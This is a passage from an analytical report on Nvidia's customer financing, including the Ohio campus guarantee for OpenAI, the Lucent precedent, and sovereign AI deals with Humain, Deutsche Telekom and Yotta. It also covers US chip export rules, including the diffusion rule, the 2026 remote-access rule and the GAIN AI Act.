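The last item, nearly two-thirds of the sum, is a guarantee for OpenAI, which is not a neocloud. The $20 billion is for the leases that Nvidia plans to pass on to other companies, which it has not named. Support that clearly goes to neoclouds therefore comes to about $46.5 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers in the quarter to October.

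Most of this support also came too late to explain the sales so far. Kress expected neoclouds to expand from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and the take-or-pay payments begin only after that. A promise of future payments can help a neocloud borrow before any are due, and $7 billion of shares can support several times that much debt. Even so, neoclouds must have paid for most of their 2026 purchases with money that Nvidia had not guaranteed.

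### The Ohio campus

The $105 billion guarantee concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SoftBank's SB Energy is developing in nine phases. OpenAI is to lease space there for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must pay specified parts of its rent and power bills. Each guarantee starts when the lease it covers starts and shrinks over the lease's twenty years. The first starts in fiscal 2029. The guarantees also end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia may choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts on similar terms.

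In November, Kress said that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She may have meant Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds rather than Ohio, but the filing also ties the Ohio guarantees to the progress of construction. Nvidia might therefore lose nothing on a phase that is never built.

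In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Vera Rubin systems cost about $40 billion a gigawatt, so filling the site once would bring Nvidia $170 billion in revenue. At the margins Nvidia expects, over $120 billion of that would be gross profit, more than the most it could have to pay. OpenAI might also replace the chips several times during the leases.

The campus does make Nvidia's sales less dependent on one hyperscaler, Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. With its own sites, OpenAI could keep using Nvidia's chips even if Microsoft bought fewer.

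But the guarantee doesn't add a new user of accelerators, because OpenAI was already one of the largest, with existing or planned commitments for some 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment by August 2026. In the bargaining formula, new customers help Nvidia by raising *r*, its earnings from selling elsewhere. Exclusivity instead lowers *b*, the buyer's gain from its own alternative, because OpenAI can't install its own chip, Jalapeño, at this site. The condition applies only to this campus, so OpenAI can still use its chips at other sites.

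The Ohio deal is therefore mainly a way to keep one large buyer. Nvidia has promised it more than twice as much as all the neoclouds together, and plans to support the credit of another leading AI developer for nearly 2 gigawatts. Kress expected developers that relied on Nvidia's finances to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028, or about $185 billion at the growth rate the company now forecasts. If credit on this scale affects who controls computing power, it may well concentrate that control among a few AI developers. One tenant on an enormous campus would also be easier for an overseer to monitor than dozens of small cloud companies.

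### Circular financing and the telecom precedent

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Nvidia's money or credit helps a customer buy its chips, Nvidia records the sale as revenue, and the higher revenue lets it support more customers. Investors may then mistake demand that Nvidia has partly funded for demand that would exist without its support. Kress raised this criticism herself in August and said, "We see it differently."

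The usual precedent for Nvidia's financing of its customers is Lucent, the American maker of telephone equipment that AT&T spun off in 1996. Deregulation had encouraged many new phone companies to build networks, and Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, close to a quarter of its roughly $34 billion in yearly revenue. When investors stopped funding the new companies, many went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their future orders. Its revenue fell to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002, partly because it had spun off some of its businesses.

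Winstar, a wireless broadband company, had a $2 billion financing deal with the equipment maker Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. American courts later found that Lucent had used its control over Winstar to make it buy equipment well before it needed any, which raised Lucent's reported sales. A supplier that finances its customers can thus gain control over them as well as sales. Such control could be useful to a regulator if Nvidia's financing contracts set conditions on who may rent the chips.

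Nvidia's promises are larger than Lucent's were relative to revenue. Its $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments is about 39 percent of the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027, or 14 percent without Ohio. The comparison is crude because Nvidia would pay only if its customers got into trouble, and the payments could be spread over as many as twenty years, whereas much of Lucent's support was loans.

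Nvidia's defenders emphasize that difference. "We're not making loans," Kress told investors, and she said independent lenders still judged every neocloud project on its merits. The second claim is weaker than the first, because a lender with a guarantee from Nvidia cares less whether the neocloud will find customers. If it doesn't, Nvidia will pay for part of the site.

They also point to a difference in demand. Much of the optical fiber that phone companies laid in the late 1990s carried no traffic for years, while Kress said in August that customers were using all the Nvidia capacity in every cloud. But rents for some chips fell in November, which showed how quickly demand can change. Another customer can use the accelerators, but other phone companies could also have used Lucent's switches, and they already had too many of their own.

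The difference in financial strength is much more convincing. Nvidia made a profit of $118 billion in the six months to July 2026, so about two months' profit would cover all $36 billion of its take-or-pay commitments. Lucent's profit in 2000 was a small fraction of what it had promised. A collapse among the neoclouds would probably hurt Nvidia without threatening its survival.

Nvidia's financing could also undo the spread of chips to new owners. Lucent's credit created customers who disappeared when the lending stopped. If heavily indebted neoclouds failed in the same way, their lenders would sell the chips to whoever could pay. Hyperscalers and large AI developers would be obvious buyers, so ownership could become more concentrated than before. A hurried sale might also send chips to small buyers whom nobody had checked.

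### The retreat of late 2026

Nvidia began to pull back almost as soon as the program started. It announced the financing in July, and on August 26 Kress told investors that revenue sharing could bring in billions. The next day, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had halted parts of the program. The Austrian summary *Nvidia pausiert Finanzierungsprogramm für Cloud-Kunden* (trend.at, 2026) places the decision in the preceding week, so Nvidia probably made it at about the time of Kress's remarks. *Nvidia Pauses Some Revenue-Sharing Deals With AI Cloud Firms* (Holloway, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not confirm how much it had stopped.

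In August, Kress reportedly cut the Ohio guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion. Dina, relaying the Journal, attributes the cut to Kress's doubts about the deal. By October, Huang was telling neoclouds to get their own customers to pay in advance. Kress became interim chief executive in November and told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. She called the conditions on its guarantees a clarification of existing terms. In practice, they require a customer to secure its own financing before it can rely on Nvidia's support.

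Nvidia did not withdraw altogether. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that in October it was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in November at $540 billion, including $390 billion for supplies. If that total excludes guarantees, as the comparable July figure of $422 billion did, commitments other than those for supplies rose slightly, from $143 billion to $150 billion. Nvidia seems to have kept its existing promises while adding new support more slowly.

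Nvidia also kept supplying the neoclouds. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first companies to receive Vera Rubin systems, according to secwatch.observer. ACIE sales in the quarter to October almost tripled from a year earlier. ACIE's share of data center revenue fell by one percentage point that quarter, but this is weak evidence that the retreat had any effect, because a deal that Nvidia paused in August would mostly have led to chip sales in later quarters.

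The sources give two main reasons for the pause. In the Journal's account, as Dina relays it, Huang and Kress doubted that some of the deals would be profitable. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) instead cites legal risk. A chip seller that owns part of a cloud company, guarantees its income and takes a cut of its revenue has considerable influence over it, and rival clouds might complain that Nvidia favors the companies it backs. If legal risk was the main reason, the pause is weak evidence of how much Nvidia wants other buyers. Both reasons may have mattered, but doubts about returns better explain the Ohio reduction, since that deal involved an AI developer and no revenue sharing.

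The timing of Nvidia's retreat fits poorly with the view that fear of the hyperscalers drives its financing. In Dina's account, Huang questioned the guarantees for smaller companies at about the time he told his staff that large cloud companies planned to use other chips. If his main concern had been to reduce Nvidia's dependence on the hyperscalers, their plans would have given him a reason to spend more. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to about 75 percent after the retreat. It evidently did not expect tighter financing to slow its growth much the following year.

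However, Nvidia may have wanted other buyers just as much but found that neoclouds had become an expensive way to get them. When rents fall, hyperscalers need fewer of Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia needs other customers more. Lower rents also weaken the neoclouds and make each guarantee more likely to cost Nvidia money. In the example, Nvidia loses most at a rent of 0.3, when it would also struggle most to sell chips elsewhere.

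The pressure was therefore strong enough for Nvidia to promise neoclouds tens of billions of dollars, but doubts about the financial return soon outweighed it. Huang's return as chief executive will not necessarily reverse this retreat, because he started it himself. The retreat makes customers with their own money more attractive to Nvidia. Apart from very large companies such as SpaceX, these are mainly governments.

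## Sales to governments and national cloud companies

Governments can pay for chips out of taxes, oil income or cheap borrowing, so they need Nvidia's credit less than a young neocloud does. Nvidia calls these sales "sovereign AI". The term has no fixed meaning, but people mostly use it for AI that a country can run without permission from a foreign company or government.

A country can have some kinds of control over a data center without others. A local company may own the chips while foreign staff run them and decide who gets access. The chips may be inside the country but belong to a company that a foreign court can order to hand over data. Or a local company may own and run its chips abroad, where electricity is cheaper.

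Microsoft's data centers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, are Emirati only in location. At Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site planned for Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 was to build the data center, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. In August 2026, Kress presented two Indian clouds to investors as examples of regional neoclouds. One of them, Neysa, had announced a deal six months earlier that would give the American investment firm Blackstone a majority stake.

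Kress said that sovereign sales run "primarily through the regional neoclouds". A cloud company therefore usually pays Nvidia, rather than a ministry, and the sovereign label does not show who will run or rent the chips.

### How much Nvidia sells this way

Nvidia reported in August that sovereign revenue grew 35 percent in one quarter and more than tripled in a year, but gave no dollar amount. The best starting point is Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Kress put sovereign revenue for fiscal 2026 at more than $30 billion, over three times the previous year's. That was about 15 percent of data center revenue. If all of it belonged to ACIE, it was about 43 percent of that category.

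These figures suggest that sovereign revenue was roughly $20 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about half of ACIE. If the $30 billion for fiscal 2026 had come in evenly, the quarter to July 2025 would have brought in $7.5 billion, which triples to $22.5 billion. Sales were rising during the year, so the true starting figure was probably lower. If it was $6 billion, tripling gives $18 billion. Growth of 35 percent to $20 billion would have added about $5 billion of ACIE's $8 billion increase in the quarter.

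Growth seems to have slowed after that. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November call, reports that sovereign revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, about as fast as ACIE as a whole. Kress attributed ACIE's growth since July mainly to deliveries of Vera Rubin to the leading neoclouds and to AI developers that had begun building their own data centers. She did not mention governments in that explanation.

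The estimate depends on what Nvidia counts as sovereign. In February, Kress said the main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. None is a Gulf state, although the Gulf deals had received the most attention. Nebius, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam, signed a contract in September 2025 worth at least $17 billion to supply Microsoft with computing power from a data center in New Jersey. If Nvidia counts Nebius's purchases as Dutch sovereign sales, its sovereign revenue includes chips located in the United States and used by a hyperscaler.

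Location is similarly unclear for Singapore, which has little room or power for large data centers. Companies based there often put their machines in neighboring Malaysia. Half of ACIE is therefore probably an upper limit on what governments and their national projects use.

### Nvidia's offer to governments

Nvidia tells these buyers that it is "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud" because it owns no cloud of its own. It also tells them that a country can give land and power to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler".

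The first claim is somewhat persuasive because several of Nvidia's rivals sell computing power mainly as a service. A country that wants to use Amazon's Trainium chips has to rent them from Amazon, whose staff can see the account and close it, while a country that buys from Nvidia can own the machines and choose who runs them. But AMD also offers this, and Google now sells TPU systems too, so Nvidia's advantage is shrinking.

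Nvidia also isn't fully neutral among cloud companies, because it supports some neoclouds by buying their shares and providing guarantees. A national cloud company without such support may have to compete against a company that has it. Kress said in November that all customers pay uniform prices and that Nvidia allocates chips according to whether the customer's site is ready and its funding is in place. A guarantee from Nvidia can help a customer get that funding, so the allocation rule can favor companies Nvidia already supports. Uniform prices also seem to conflict with Epoch AI's assumption that hyperscalers get a discount, unless Nvidia's policy has changed or allows volume discounts.

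Kress overstated the second claim. Governments evidently do let foreign hyperscalers build when they want the investment. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI data center project in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, and the state supported it with land and other incentives. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all built in the Gulf.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true, because power is scarce in many places and a politician may find it easier to justify giving it to a domestic company. Kress gave no example of a government refusing a site to a hyperscaler and then giving it to a local cloud company. Such an example would be good evidence that regional clouds bring Nvidia capacity that the hyperscalers could not have used. Without one, regional clouds may have taken some land and power that hyperscalers would otherwise have used, and Nvidia would have sold chips for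 those sites either way.

### Three projects

The table compares national projects involving Humain, Deutsche Telekom and Yotta. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025. Deutsche Telekom is Germany's largest telecom company. Yotta, which Kress named alongside Neysa, is an Indian data center company. The information comes from announcements by the companies, their partners and their governments up to February 2026.

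| | Humain | Deutsche Telekom | Yotta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Private shareholders, with about 28% held by the German state | Hiranandani, a private Indian property group |
| Location | Saudi Arabia, with some chips planned for the United States | Munich | Near Delhi and Mumbai |
| Operator | Humain, with American partners at some sites | Deutsche Telekom | Yotta |
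| Main renters | xAI is the largest announced | Industrial companies | Nvidia, and AI developers with government support |
| Funding | Mostly Saudi state money | €1 billion from the partners | Over $2 billion for the newest project |
| Chips promised | Up to 600,000 in three years | 10,000 | 20,736 in the newest project |
| Firmest figure | American approval for up to 35,000 | Almost 10,000 in operation | 8,192 older chips offered to a government program |
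| American license | Required, with security and reporting conditions | Not required at the time | Not required at the time |

Within days of its launch, Humain announced with Nvidia that it would install 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a first phase and several hundred thousand over five years, using up to 500 megawatts. In November 2025 the target became as many as 600,000 in three years, some of them at sites in the United States. In the same week, the US Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to 35,000 GB300s each to Humain and G42.

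The approval covered exports of up to 35,000 chips, almost twice the number in the first phase but only about 6 percent of the new target. That many chips would use between 50 and 100 megawatts, judging by the power needs of CoreWeave's older chips and Nvidia's coming generation. The number of chips in use could be lower than the number approved, because a licensed company may not have a finished building to put them in and Nvidia may not have enough to send.

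Humain's largest announced tenant is xAI, which was to use a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Humain later invested $3 billion in xAI, now part of SpaceX, so Saudi state money supports both Humain and its tenant. This arrangement gives Nvidia another chip owner with its own funds, but it does much less to increase the number of independent users, because xAI was already one of the largest owners of Nvidia's chips. If SpaceX stopped expanding, Nvidia would lose a customer and Humain would lose a tenant at the same time.

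Deutsche Telekom's project is much smaller and moved faster. The company and Nvidia announced it in June 2025, gave the cost as €1 billion in November, and opened the site in Munich in February 2026 with almost all of the promised 10,000 GPUs. The German company SAP provides part of the software. The project is intended for manufacturers such as Siemens that want to run simulations and train robots without sending their data to an American cloud.

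This project is the most national of the three, since the operator, the site and most of the intended users are German. Deutsche Telekom said the project would increase the AI computing power available in Germany by about half. The order is small for Nvidia, as Amazon's latest purchase, of 2 million GPUs, was 200 times as large.

European projects can reach a size that matters to Nvidia by serving American hyperscalers, as the British neocloud Nscale shows. Kress named Nscale as one of the companies that Nvidia had helped to build. In October 2025, it agreed to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s, more than half of them in Texas and the rest in Norway, Portugal and Britain. The deal is about 20 times as large as Deutsche Telekom's. Nscale adds a buyer for Nvidia's chips but does little to reduce Nvidia's dependence on Microsoft.

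Yotta's record shows how installations can lag behind plans. In late 2023 it said it would have 16,384 GPUs running by June 2024 and 32,768 by the end of 2025. Its first 4,000 or so H100s arrived in early 2024. In January 2025 it offered 8,192 H100s and 1,024 smaller chips to the Indian government's national AI program. It may have kept other chips for private customers, but the offer suggests that it was well behind schedule.

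India's government program pays up to 40 percent of the cost of computing power in India for approved users. One of them, the Indian developer Sarvam, received access to 4,096 H100s to build models for Indian languages, and trained them with Yotta's support. The government does not own the chips, and it can support another cloud company if it is dissatisfied with Yotta.

In February 2026, the Indian company Yotta announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on its newest project, a cluster of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs due to open by August. Nvidia agreed to use part of the cluster for its own cloud service in a four-year arrangement worth more than $1 billion, so its spending could cover about half the cost of the project. Nvidia may need the capacity, since it does a great deal of research and has customers in Asia. But because Nvidia is Yotta's largest known tenant, Yotta is not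 yet a source of demand that would survive without Nvidia's own spending.

These projects suggest that sovereign buyers help Nvidia less in a dispute with the hyperscalers than sales of $20 billion a quarter would imply. They improve Nvidia's fallback only if they would buy more chips when a hyperscaler bought fewer. Deutsche Telekom might do so, but on a small scale. Humain has the money to buy many more, but it would need Washington's permission. Nscale would have trouble buying any more if Microsoft were the one cutting back.

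### Whether Nvidia created the demand

Nvidia began promoting sovereign AI well before most of these projects existed. In February 2024, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence. Governments were an obvious choice if Nvidia was looking for buyers who could not design their own chips. Huang has since spent much time meeting heads of state.

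Governments had their own reasons to invest in computing power. They worried about depending on foreign clouds, losing industries to countries with more computing power, and having models that handled their languages badly. India approved its AI program in March 2024 with a budget of more than $1 billion. The European Union announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Because Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, it will receive much of this spending whether or not it lobbies for it.

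Large national totals can also be mostly private demand. When Nvidia announced in October 2025 that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs, the government's share was a little over 50,000. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver were to take the rest for chip factories, cars, robots and online services. They would probably have bought many of those GPUs without a national program.

American policy is another possible cause. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications. Federal lenders and diplomats help these groups win contracts. The order's stated purposes include spreading American technology and making other countries less dependent on technology from American adversaries. A sale to Humain serves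 this policy even if Nvidia has no worries about its large customers.

The timing of the Gulf deals supports the view that American policy explains them. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had wanted more of Nvidia's chips for years, and Huang was courting them by early 2024, but large sales had to wait for American licenses. In 2025 the American government became more willing to approve the sales, while Nvidia's motive and the buyers' wishes changed little.

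Washington and Nvidia have different aims for who should run the chips. An American official can be satisfied when Microsoft installs Nvidia's chips in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft obtained licenses for its Emirati data centers before G42 and Humain received approval. Nvidia gets the same revenue from such a sale as from one to a regional cloud, but remains dependent on Microsoft. If Nvidia's concern about its large customers influences these deals, it should affect whether the chips go to a hyperscaler or a regional cloud more than how many a country receives.

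Better evidence on that choice would come from the following sources:

- **Tender documents.** A government that asks for a set amount of computing power and accepts bids from several vendors has demand of its own. One that copies Nvidia's reference design into its requirements may have acquired the demand from Nvidia.
- **Financing terms.** If Nvidia gives national clouds better credit than equally risky private ones, it values something about them besides the sale.
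- **Allocation during the shortage.** Chips that Nvidia sends to a regional cloud while a hyperscaler with a finished building waits would indicate a strategic preference. Kress's rule about ready sites and funding, if Nvidia follows it, would rule this out.
- **Projects after Nvidia's retreat.** National projects that go ahead on the same scale without Nvidia's financial support probably did not depend on its push.

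The evidence so far is mixed on whether state demand or Nvidia's own push to sell chips drives these sales. Humain also agreed to buy chips from AMD and other suppliers, which suggests that the Saudi state wants computing power from whoever will sell it. Yotta's newest project looks more like the result of Nvidia's push, because Nvidia is paying for so much of the capacity. Nvidia's revenue from sovereign customers kept growing in the quarter after it cut back its support, but this is only weak evidence of state demand, because most chips delivered that quarter must have gone to sites that had arranged their funding earlier.

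State demand and American policy can together explain most of the spending, but Nvidia's efforts seem to have more influence on which companies receive it. A country that wants AI within its borders could rent it from a hyperscaler's local data center. Nvidia makes it easier for a government to choose a regional company instead by supplying such companies with designs, software, introductions to customers and sometimes credit. This support is enough to increase the number of operators, even if it adds little to the total number of chips.

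### Whether national ownership ends dependence

Critics of these projects object that a country gains little independence by replacing an American cloud with an American chip vendor. Most of the alternative AI clouds that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung studied already had a strategic partnership with Nvidia. Along with processors, a national cloud usually buys from Nvidia the networking equipment, the data center design and the software that its customers' programs run on. A buyer that cannot assemble its own system will find it hard to replace Nvidia's.

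In the bargaining model, a national cloud company has a poor fallback. Microsoft can threaten to use its own Maia chip for some of its work, whereas Yotta has spent years building a business around Nvidia's products. National clouds should therefore expect to pay more per chip than the hyperscalers they want to replace. They will face the same problem every few years, when they have to buy replacements from Nvidia.

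The dependence extends to models. Japan's national AI company, Noetra, announced a partnership with Nvidia in July 2026 to build a data center for developing open models, which anyone can download and run. In September, Nvidia signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share such models. Hugging Face serves more than 18 million developers, according to Eastmoney (东方财富网). If the purchase goes through, a national project could get its chips, software and starting models all from Nvidia.

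Nvidia is also subject to American law and politics. The United States can refuse licenses for the next generation of chips even if Nvidia wants to sell them. Nvidia said that senior American officials provided input when its board reinstated Huang in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). This may discourage a foreign government that buys from Nvidia to avoid American influence.

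Defenders of national ownership reply that depending on a chip vendor is less dangerous than depending on a cloud company. A cloud company can suspend a customer within minutes, whereas chips already delivered keep working even if the vendor refuses to ship more. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contained no backdoors, spyware or kill switches that could disable them remotely. A country that owns its machines would therefore have several years to find another supplier if its vendor cut it off.

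Using a national cloud company also affects who has legal control over data. American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval. A manufacturer that uses Deutsche Telekom's site in Munich still depends on Nvidia for hardware, but Nvidia does not hold the manufacturer's data and cannot close its cloud account.

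Some buyers can also limit their dependence by using several vendors. Humain's agreements with AMD give it experience with other chips and a better fallback in its next negotiation with Nvidia. Using several vendors is most practical for inference. It costs more because engineers have to maintain two sets of software, and a small national cloud may not be able to afford it. Nearly all the alternative chips also come from American designers and the same Taiwanese foundry that Nvidia uses, so using several vendors protects buyers more from Nvidia's prices than from American export rules.

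The reply is convincing for a country that wants its hospitals, ministries and factories to keep working through a political dispute. It is much weaker for a country that wants to develop leading AI models, because that requires a growing number of the newest chips, and the ones it has will soon be inadequate. Noetra and Humain aim to develop such models. National ownership changes who controls their current machines, but the supply of the next generation remains under American control.

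The United States can use that dependence to set conditions. Humain had to accept security and reporting requirements to get its first 35,000 chips, and it will probably need further approvals to get close to 600,000. Deutsche Telekom bought its chips without a license, so the American government had no similar chance to ask who would use them.

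## Export rules and Nvidia's case against them

US export law requires a license for many chip sales, which lets the government attach conditions to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses. Nvidia has campaigned against most extensions of this system. When it succeeds, its search for customers changes the export rules as well as who buys its chips.

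### How an export license works

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the country and the buyer. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

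BIS restricts chips rated 4,800 or higher. It also restricts some weaker chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them to get around the limit.

The applicant, which may be Nvidia or a server maker, tells BIS how many chips it wants to send, who will receive them and what they are for. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application too. BIS may refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as regular reports. It announces in advance whether it will lean toward approval, lean toward refusal, or favor neither, which it calls case-by-case review. The law also covers chips that never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them with American technology. A Taiwanese server maker shipping to Riyadh therefore needs a license just as Nvidia would.

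A limit on a chip's rating gives the vendor a reason to design a product just below it. Nvidia did this repeatedly for China, most recently with the H20, which had a rating under 2,400 but fast memory that made it good at inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. A limit on buyers works only if the seller knows who owns the buyer. BIS goes by the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. A limit on a country can cap the total number of chips, and the United States once came close to doing this for most of the world.

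### The diffusion rule

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The United States and 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed blocked. Most other countries, including India and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle tier. For each of these countries, the rule would have capped ordinary buyers' total imports through 2027 at chips with a combined rating of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, would not have counted toward the cap.

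National projects would soon have reached their countries' allowances. The chips in Yotta's newest Indian cluster are rated at 36,000 or more each, so 20,736 of them would have used up about 95 percent of India's allowance. The 35,000 chips that Washington later approved for Humain would have exceeded Saudi Arabia's by more than half. A trusted national company could have applied for a higher limit of its own, which would have risen to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

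Hyperscalers had an easier route. An American cloud company could have obtained a single authorization for the whole middle tier if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of 3 million H100s could then have put the equivalent of 210,000 in India, four times as many as all of India's ordinary buyers combined could have bought.

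Much of the overseas growth would thus have gone through the companies Nvidia already depended on. Nvidia objected to the rule on other grounds. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia still complained that the rule would have put most countries in the middle tier under a burdensome licensing scheme.

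Microsoft also objected to the diffusion rule, though it would probably have qualified for the easier route. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to remove the caps on middle-tier countries, warning that customers there would turn to China. Nvidia's opposition to the rule is therefore poor evidence that it had a motive other companies lacked.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies would have had to comply. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one.

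### The law in December 2026

The replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It formally rescinded the diffusion rule and has no country caps. The table shows the main license requirements for leading AI chips.

| Destination or user | License needed? |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there | Yes, wherever the chips go |
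| A data center anywhere that rents a large amount of computing power to such companies | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others in two further groups of countries | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and India | No, unless one of the first two rows applies |

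Control over remote access is the largest change, because it ends the freedom of Chinese companies to rent these chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data center or in several linked ones. This is about 760 H100s. Dividing by 16 bits gives a speed of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold would need

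10<sup>26</sup> / (7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or more than four years, to reach the training-run threshold in Biden's executive order. The limit is low enough to cover almost any serious attempt to train a leading model, and much smaller projects as well.

The rule also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, regardless of who owns the chips by then. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those run by online retailers and social media companies.

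The exemption for American companies in the five newly added countries may matter just as much for Nvidia's customer base. Microsoft can send accelerators to its own site in Malaysia if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for a license and wait. BIS chose the five countries because it saw an unusually high risk of diversion there, but the exemption also gives American buyers an advantage over the regional clouds that Nvidia has been cultivating. It applies to American companies of any size, so CoreWeave also benefits, but Nebius, a Dutch company, does not.

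The new license requirement for Singapore will probably affect fewer chips than Nvidia's accounts suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 came from customers with a billing address in Singapore. But Nvidia said that 99 percent of the revenue from controlled data center chips billed there came from American companies, and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

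The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that loss weakens Nvidia's bargaining position with the hyperscalers. Chinese companies that rented chips in Southeast Asia gave neoclouds there income that did not depend on Microsoft or any other American hyperscaler.

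### A bill that divided Nvidia from its customers

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Before shipping advanced chips to China or another arms-embargoed country, a seller would have had to certify that it had first offered them to American customers and that those customers were not still waiting for orders. The Senate's version would also have let approved American companies send chips to their own data centers in many other countries without a license.

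Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Nvidia added in its filing that the act could let private Americans "review and overturn" the government's licensing decisions.

Two of Nvidia's largest customers disagreed with it and supported the bill, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Microsoft did so publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff of their support, according to unnamed sources. Google and Meta had not taken a position.

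The earlier bargaining example shows how these buyers could gain from a right of first refusal. Other buyers offer 26 for a chip, and the hyperscaler pays 28. If the hyperscaler can claim any chip by matching the outside offer, it need not pay more than 26. Foreign buyers who keep losing chips this way may stop bidding, and then the supplier's fallback drops back to 10 and the price to 20. A right of first refusal would therefore weaken Nvidia's threat to sell to foreign customers instead. However, the right in the bill covered only sales to China and similar countries, so Nvidia could still have used buyers in Europe, India or the Gulf as leverage.

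A simpler possible explanation for the support is that chips were scarce, and any buyer waiting for them would welcome a rule that moved it up the line. Either way, the episode is direct evidence that Nvidia and two of its largest customers wanted different rules about who gets chips first. It does not show that hyperscalers favor export controls in general, since Microsoft had argued against the diffusion rule nine months earlier.

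Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. Huang had visited Washington that week and called the act even more harmful to the United States than the diffusion rule. Days later, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, BIS agreed to consider such sales case by case, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

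Nvidia had avoided a law that would have given its American customers a formal claim on its chips, but that policy made a milder version of the bill a condition of the license. BIS required sellers to certify that H200 exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and it limited shipments to China to half the volume that went to American buyers.

Nvidia spent little on this campaign for a company of its size. In 2024 it disclosed $640,000 of federal lobbying, compared with about $19 million for Amazon and about $10 million for Microsoft. Its total rose to several million dollars in 2025. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they do not show how much Nvidia spent on export rules. They also mostly leave out Huang's own talks with the president, which seem to have mattered more than the paid lobbying.

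### Nvidia's argument and the replies

Nvidia opposes export controls. It argues that foreign buyers will get chips anyway, that refusing to sell to them helps Chinese rivals, and that the United States is better off if the world runs on American chips.

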